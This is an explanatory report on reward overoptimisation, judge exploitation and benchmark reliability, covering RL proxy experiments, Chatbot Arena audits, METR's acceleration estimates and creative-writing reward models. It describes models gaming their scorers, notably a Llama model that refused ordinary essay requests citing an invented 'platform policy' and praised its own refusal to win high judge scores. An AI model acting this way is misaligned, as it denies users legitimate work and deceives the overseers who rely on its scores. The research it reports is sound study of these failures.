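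In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true reward favoured short average commutes, while the proxy favoured high average speed. Smaller neural networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed other drivers slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were on the highway and no longer had to slow down, but it made the average commute much longer, because some cars never reached their destinations.

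Under five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those cases it dropped abruptly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A developer who extrapolated from smaller networks would have missed these drops. Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have helped much either, since the two were positively correlated in most of the cases where the agent exploited the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

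In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They therefore did not find that the more capable model exploited the proxy sooner, though they compared only two sizes. They also warned that their formulas might not hold once models could actively manipulate the proxy.

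### Models that learned to fool their judges

A 2026 experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, produced behaviour much closer to manipulation. They tested whether an LLM judge that reasons before scoring is safer to train on than one that scores immediately. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. The judges without reasoning had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The main reasoning judges had 4 or 8 billion, and the researchers trained them first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then, through reinforcement learning, to match its scores.

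These judges then supplied the reward for training three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the models' responses to 1,000 prompts not used in training.

Almost all the models ended with close to the maximum score from the judge they trained on. When that judge did not reason, the gold judge's scores rose for a while and then fell steeply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

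An ordinary test of the judges would not have predicted this. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gold judge | Did models also end with high gold scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | No |
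| 8B, brief reasoning | 79.9 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitating the gold judge | 85.1 | No |
| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, full reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table was one of those that failed. Agreement is measured on a fixed set of existing answers, but training pushes the model toward new answers that the judge gets wrong.

Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the full reasoning judges' apparent success and found that the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. When a user requested an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success, the model refused, citing a "platform policy". It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and a made-up policy that banned essays of exactly this kind. The researchers found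 the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected.

The gold judge had instructions to look for text written to win a high score and to treat it as very poor work. In the essay example, the judge accepted the invented policy, found no such text and gave a score of 9. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to target this trick, but the judge still missed it.

The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on the creative prompts and 86.2% on the technical ones, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%.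 Its outputs included invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The two Qwen models did not score as high, so the result may depend on the starting model.

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning was essential to the high gold scores. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning matters. A less encouraging explanation fits the results at least as well. The small judges may have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its strengths, so that the same outputs fooled both.

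### How well the remedies work

The same design lets researchers test remedies by checking whether the gold score peaks later, peaks higher or stops falling.

**Larger reward models.** Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, β fell steadily as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79, so developers can optimise further before the gold score starts to fall. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of data.

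An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose five models score an answer 2, 2.1, 1.9, 2 and 7, and the 7 is a mistake. The average is 3, so the mistake still raises the reward. Taking the lowest score instead gives 1.9. Another option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. If the penalty is half the variance, the result is 1.0.

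Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under the two cautious rules, the gold score did not fall. In reinforcement learning, these rules reduced the fall, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

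Results with human preference data were less favourable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had no gold standard, so they used a larger reward model and a separate language model as evaluators. On one summarisation task, summaries selected with a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble with separately pretrained members raised it to 90%.

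Some errors survived because every member of the ensemble made them. If all five models in the example above had given the answer a 7, all three rules would have returned 7. About 8% of the answers in a chat assistant's preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were. In another task, summaries doubled in length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble removes independent errors, but if its members share a bias, training converges on the model that is best according to the biased average.

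Coste's ensembles probably did better partly because much of the error in that experiment was random by design. Ensembling can also take less compute than training and running several separate models. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three scoring heads reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models.

In theory, a KL penalty can fail when rewards have heavy tails, but its weakness in these experiments was simpler. Gao and colleagues found that at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the models exploited the judge at all four.

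A strong enough penalty can prevent the fall, but it also holds back improvement. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. When they used a cautious ensemble, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and hardly reduced performance.

Developers can pause training, collect new preferences on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d, Gao's formula predicts that the gold score will be β × d × log k higher than without retraining. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it includes no reduction in the loss from ordinary noise.

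In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a small language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Retraining the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, partly because this gave it more data. But retraining on only the newest preferences also helped a great deal, even though it used no more data than the first round, so newer preferences are useful beyond adding data. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained.

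Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they restarted each round from the original model and trained it against the improved reward model. When they continued from the latest model instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. This is relevant to self-improvement loops, in which each version usually builds on the last.

Refreshing works because the gold standard keeps supplying new judgements, which outside the laboratory usually have to come from people. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to do without new judgements by using the language model's internal activations to update a small part of the reward model at every training step. Their method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark, by 5.2% to 8.0%. However, each update treats the answers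 that the reward model already scores highest as better than those it scores lowest, so it could reinforce a confident mistake. Win rates on an automatic benchmark are also weak evidence here, given how Liu's models scored on Arena-Hard.

### What a synthetic gold standard cannot show

All these experiments measure the gap between a proxy and a gold standard. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot detect a second gap, between the gold standard and what people want. Human raters may prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked. A gold model trained on their choices would inherit that preference, and both the proxy and gold scores would rise as a language model exploited it.

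A falling gold score is therefore fairly good evidence that optimisation has gone too far, because a gold judge with a constant bias would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. *Rubric Dropout* makes this argument but concedes that it fails if the judge's errors change as the model changes. A rising gold score is much weaker evidence of improvement. In Liu's experiment, it rose fastest after the model had found a way to avoid the task, and only reading the outputs exposed the problem.

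Using several gold standards helps if they are different enough. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used two gold reward models whose scores had a correlation of 0.925. A result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one model, but both could still miss the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this problem. Their evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less reward hacking than a language model that had not been trained on that data.

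Even when the true reward is an exact formula, someone has to decide what it includes. In Pan's glucose simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward as the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. A patient with good insurance might consider the same result a success.

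Researchers can check a gold standard directly against human judgments on a sample of answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* did this for its panel of three frontier models. On medical and science answers, each model's agreement with human graders scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point scale, which is about the same as human graders' agreement with one another. This supports using the panel to grade similar answers, but a model in training may later produce kinds of answers that no human has graded.

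## Audits of benchmarks and output counts as measures of capability

Public leaderboards and benchmarks have no gold standard to check their scores against, so to judge how far to trust the scores, researchers have to audit how they are produced. The most detailed audit concerns Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that developers use to train reward models. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

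### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues gathered records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several versions of a model privately and could then publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested 10, and no academic laboratory tested any. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

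Private testing raises the published score even if all versions are equally good, just as picking the best of a hundred equal models does on a fixed benchmark. Here the random error comes from which users happen to vote. With 27 equally good versions and normally distributed errors, the highest score is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the true level. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the company gains about 20 points without improving the model.

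The error shrinks as votes accumulate. Between evenly matched models, and ignoring ties, the observed win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√V after V votes, and each percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points of score. An error of 10 points therefore corresponds to about 1,200 votes. The same arithmetic gives these average false gains:

| Votes per version | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
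|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to LMArena's live site without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. The operators are right, but a company with many entries gets its advantage from that noise.

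The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and puts the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, so it is plausible for equally good versions. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. Voting noise is much smaller, so the versions would have to differ in how much voters really like them.

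Versions of a real model often differ. Singh and colleagues also submitted two candidates for another Cohere model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, and these scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena argues that a gain this large has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. The chosen version is probably better at winning votes on the site, but it may not be better at the tasks its eventual users give it.

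LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says any developer may submit as many versions as the system has room for, under a policy it published in March 2024. It keeps collecting votes after a model's release. These new votes played no part in choosing the version, so they work like a held-out evaluation and gradually correct a score inflated by luck. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. This deals with the noise, but the public still can't see the unpublished versions' scores, which the programmer Simon Willison considers a valuable signal in their own right. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

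### Access to the test questions

A company that tests more versions also sees more of the questions. Fixed benchmarks become contaminated when test questions or close copies get into a model's training data. Prompts repeat even on Chatbot Arena, which should be less exposed because users write new ones every day. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations and found that about a fifth of the prompts in an average month were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

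To measure the effect of Arena data, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures that differed only in their share of it. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy without Arena data won 23.5% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, the copy with 30% won 42.7% and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

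LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the experiment does not show a gain in human votes. This objection is serious because Liu and colleagues fooled the judge of a later version of the same benchmark with invented policies. The MMLU scores suggest that the improvement did not carry over to other kinds of task, but MMLU is a narrow check because practice at answering chat prompts would hardly help with exam questions.

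### Whether benchmarks measure what their names say

A model can also do well on a test without having the ability the test is named for, even if nobody has gamed or leaked the test. Psychologists call the match between a test and the ability it is meant to measure construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a team of 29 experts to review the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. They divided each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

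Of the papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% of the papers gave some evidence that their test was valid. Some benchmarks also sampled their questions poorly. If the questions come from an exam taken without calculators, for example, the numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so the benchmark is a poor test of how a model handles harder numbers.

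Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results. If two models each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, the difference between their scores on a 500-question test will have a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. A three-point lead reported without a margin of error may therefore be due to chance.

These percentages depend partly on judgement. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was a moderate 0.52, where 1 is perfect. A paper may also describe a valid test without giving evidence of its validity.

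Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, which makes it more likely that models have already trained on the questions. Like the repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena, this reuse creates an opportunity for contamination, but neither finding shows how much contamination has raised any published score. To measure that, researchers can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, then check whether models do worse on them.

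### Why benchmarks still carry information

Scores on different tests tend to rise together, which would be hard to explain if each score reflected only the quirks of its own test. ArenaHard, for example, has a 98.6% correlation with the rankings from human votes. Developers and evaluators also combine many benchmarks into a single index, which makes sense only if the benchmarks have much in common.

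Benchmark scores can correlate closely with ability across all models and still rank the best models poorly. Suppose that models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and that a benchmark adds independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between score and ability is then 0.98. Among leading models whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 2 points, it is 0.71. Such a benchmark can reliably separate this year's models from those of two years ago but still be a poor guide to which of two new releases is better, which is the choice developers face far more often.

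New tests provide stronger evidence, because developers cannot have selected their models on them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that leading models' time horizons had doubled about every four months on the original tests, and that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially after the update. Models should have done poorly on the new tasks if the earlier gains had come mainly from fitting the old ones.

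Results were weaker on the new tests that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gains on checkable tasks are real, but a developer cannot assume that they extend equally to work without an answer key.

### Lines of code, pull requests and releases

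AI companies also want to know how much faster their own research is going, and they have plenty of data on output. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

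Anthropic says it doesn't reward employees for lines of code, so employees had no reason to pad the figure. Lines of code used to be a rough sign of effort because each one took time to write. Once AI could write them quickly, that relationship broke down, much as Goodhart's equations for money did in the 1970s.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much more research an eightfold rise in code represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that half, a standard economic model puts the rise in their total output at 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. A small METR trial from early 2025 suggests about 1.8 times as many, though this figure is very uncertain. Adjusting for the extra lines lowers the estimate to about 2 times. Research also needs computing power as well as labour, and under one proposed formula,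 a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output speeds up overall progress by only about 1.8 times.

Kwa's central estimate for researchers' output is 2.5, though he notes that colleagues at METR disagree. He also warns that people now generate code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks. A METR survey (2026) found a similar gap between speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work increased by between 1.4 and 2 times.

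Survey answers can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR study, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, avoided this problem by tracking the recorded activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who did not. Autocomplete tools raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that the developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

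Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a rough illustration, suppose the two count equally and human effort stays fixed. If c is the amount of AI-assisted coding relative to before, output relative to before is

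((c^−3 + 1) / 2)^(−1/3).

Raising c to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and even unlimited coding would increase it by only 26%. Under these assumptions, doubling the code count again would add almost nothing to output.

In four app marketplaces, the same study found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. Usage is closer to what developers want than the number of releases is, but total usage may not rise even when apps improve. People have only so many hours for apps, so a better app may take users from a worse one.

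Neither Anthropic's figures nor the GitHub data come from organisations known to have set a target for the count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per person doubled among the 802 developers in the study. The share that the company later undid did not rise, though it probably would have if developers had met the target mostly by submitting careless work.

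Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, and people were looking less closely. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment. A steady reversion rate also can't show whether people merged harmless code that nobody needed.

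### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

A company can check whether its models are improving faster than before, rather than count code. METR took this approach in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

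The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

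An index must also meet a higher standard to estimate acceleration than to rank models. Suppose a company's best model scores 10, then 20 a year later, then 40 a year after that. Progress doubled in the second year if each point represents the same amount of capability, but it was steady if each doubling of the score does. The models rank in the same order either way, so evidence that a benchmark ranks models correctly can't establish which interpretation is right.

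METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and models were also strongest on such tasks in METR's new tests. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

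The precision of the estimate matters because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" that threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2, so the available benchmark data cannot settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

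## Creative work: automatic scores compared with human readers

Fiction has no correct answers to check against, so a developer who wants a model to write better stories has to score them with some substitute for a reader. Readers often disagree, partly because they want different things. Sathya, Huang and Cheng found in *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment* that people judge the creativity of an AI-written story mainly by its novelty, while their enjoyment depends on whether it moves them. Optimising for novelty alone made stories seem more creative but could leave readers less satisfied. However, expert writers have agreed closely when psychologists asked them to rank poetry and prose, as Fein, Russo and colleagues point out in *LitBench* (2025).

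Originality is harder to score because it depends on what other people have already written. A judge that reads a single story can't detect whether a thousand others share its plot. A hundred nearly identical stories can also each deserve a high score. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories and made the stories more alike.

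### How often scorers agree with readers

LitBench uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories to a prompt and upvote the ones they like. Each test item is a pair of stories on the same prompt, and a scorer is right if it picks the one with more upvotes. Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the votes differed by at least 25% and the winner appeared later than the loser, so it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. The winner was the longer story in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model they trained without this last step strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

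On 2,480 test pairs, the best general-purpose LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner 73% of the time. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs from the forum reached 78%.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures on its own benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, in genres from poetry to product reviews. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of them for errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3, and a pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators clearly preferred the same text. Standard reward models, which output a single score, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time, and LLM judges with no special training agreed 53.9% of the time. A generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before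 it scores, reached 81.8%.

That last figure is one model's result in English. The other five results for generative reward models range from 50.3% to 73.3%, and the average of all six is about 65%. The 52.7% average is also questionable, because two different standard models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. Leaving out both models raises the average to 54.7%. Although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, but a scorer that favours longer texts could still benefit.

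Ying and colleagues think standard reward models did badly because they mostly learned to detect errors, and the benchmark leaves few to detect. This probably explains only part of the gap with LitBench. Fein and colleagues read 50 LitBench pairs and found that many of the losing stories were dry or confusing, but bad grammar and incoherence were not typical. The winning stories often had a twist or a good joke.

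Differences in training are a more likely explanation. The reward models that reached 78% had learned from tens of thousands of stories on the same forum, while WritingPreferenceBench tested reward models built for other purposes, including one for mathematics. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Chinese. Two leading reward models scored over 94% on RewardBench, a general test, but under 57% on creative writing. The paper's own reward model, trained partly on 30,000 pairs of written texts, reached 64.7%.

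Choosing between two AI-written stories also seems harder than choosing between two human-written ones. Fein and colleagues generated new stories with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each of 40 prompts, and showed each pair to at least ten people. Readers chose the higher-scored story 57% of the time and the other 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, much like the judges on WritingPreferenceBench. The 57% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 78%, because it counts individual readers' choices, while the 78% is based on upvotes, which combine many people's opinions. A story that 57% of readers prefer would usually win a large vote.

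The two benchmarks also give conflicting evidence on whether a scorer should reason first. On LitBench, written-out reasoning lowered the accuracy of trained reward models to 72%. On WritingPreferenceBench, the best model was a small reward model from a reasoning series, which scored 81.8% in English. Reasoning alone does not explain that result, because another small model from the same series scored 56.8% and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model used as a judge, scored 48.1%.

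### Scores meant to measure creativity

Some metrics are designed to measure creativity directly. In August 2026, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compared seven automatic metrics with readers' ratings of human-written and AI-written short stories on eleven dimensions. The Creativity Index, which estimates how much of a text's wording is new compared with text on the web, had almost no correlation with readers' ratings of creativity. Readers also gave slightly higher ratings to stories that were more predictable to a language model, although researchers often treat unpredictability as a sign of creativity. The LLM judge was biased towards AI-written stories.

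How well automatic scores match human judgments may depend on who the readers are. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (2024) compared stories by 60 people and 60 language models. Non-experts and LLM judges rated the AI stories as more creative. Experts' ratings tended to agree with the automatic metrics, which scored the AI stories as more complex in language but less novel, surprising and diverse.

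Some of the advantage that automatic scorers give to AI comes from style. *AI is Misled by GenAI* tested this on a task in which people and models came up with ideas. AI answers scored 1.46 standard deviations higher on originality than human ones. When the researchers made the AI answers less wordy but kept the ideas, the lead fell to 0.80, so nearly half of it had come from the wording.

### What happens when models train on these scores

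Jia and colleagues at Alibaba used two methods to train the same 32-billion-parameter model on writing, mostly in Chinese. One run used a standard scalar reward model. In the other, a generative reward model wrote criteria, criticised two texts and scored both. The model being trained then received +1 if its text scored higher than another of its own texts, picked at random from the same group, and −1 otherwise.

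With the scalar reward, responses averaged 1,872 in length, and explanations of how well they met the request averaged 417. With the alternative, the averages were 1,292 and 58. These explanations account for about 60% of the difference in length. They resemble, in milder form, the invented policies that fooled LLM judges in Liu's general-purpose training experiment.

The scalar run also produced responses that degenerated into gibberish. Its model still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark with automatic scoring. This was the highest score in the comparison, above DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. On a separate reward model, which Jia and colleagues trained on human preferences for their own test prompts, it scored 2.83 and the alternative scored 3.84.

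The generative reward model led to better writing than the scalar one, although it was less accurate on pairs of creative texts (57.5% against 64.7%). This fits Liu's finding that agreement on a fixed set of answers is a poor predictor of how reliable a scorer will be during training. But the two runs also used different training algorithms, so the reward model may not account for all of the improvement. People also used 166 prompts to compare versions trained from a stronger starting model. They preferred the generative version 28 times and the scalar version 18 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and rated the rest about equal.

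Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues ran a similar test of LitBench's reward model in October 2026. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, they used it to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps. The reward kept rising, but on a separate benchmark, graded by another language model, GLM 5.2, the stories' score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

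Their remedy adds penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories along with their rewards, looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favour, and adds at most one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every story against the list, and each flaw it finds costs 0.5 points of reward. The list had collected 15 flaws by the end of training, including these:

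| Training step | Flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts or repeats itself |
| 15 | Garbled fragments in the middle of sentences |
| 25 | Stories of well over 2,000 words, padded with extra scenes and epilogues |
| 40 | Stakes that grow to a planetary or cosmic scale |
| 50 | Sentimental endings that continue long after the plot is over |
| 95 | Opponents who change sides after one short speech |
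| 135 | A late twist in which a harmful act turns out to be heroic |
| 175 | Invented documents and system logs inserted into the story |

The steps show when GLM 5.2 added each penalty, but a flaw may have appeared earlier, since the list could grow by only one item at a time.

Excessive length reappeared even though Fein and colleagues had balanced their training pairs for length. They had also excluded stories longer than 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so their training data contained nothing as long as the stories the Qwen model learned to write. This looks like another case of extremal failure.

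With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, although the reward was lower than in the first run. No people read these stories, and GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences. The method also worked in a counselling task, where two other AI judges confirmed the gain. For that task, Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 pairs that illustrated the flaws they had found, but the model in training then exploited the retrained version in mostly new ways.

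*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge with a detailed rubric instead of a trained reward model. The rubric gives up to 100 points for qualities such as voice, pacing and character, and subtracts points for faults such as cliché and weak dialogue. The researchers added a criterion against overwrought language after noticing that models optimised for the good qualities wrote purple prose.

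In their experiments, the length bias instead inflated the scores of short stories, because the judge had fewer sentences in which to find faults. Rajendhran and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, down to a minimum. A story half as long as requested receives about 71% of its original reward.

### Variety that the score leaves out

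If a reward scores each story separately, maximising it can reduce variety even when the scores are accurate. Suppose a model starts with ten equally likely plots for a prompt, and one scores 0.1 higher than the others. Without a KL penalty, the model gets the highest average reward by using that plot every time. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each plot's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.05, the favoured plot's share rises from 10% to 45%. If β is 0.02, it rises to 94%, even though few readers might notice the difference in quality.

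Human annotators can also favour conventional writing. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted these preferences perfectly would still score conventional writing higher.

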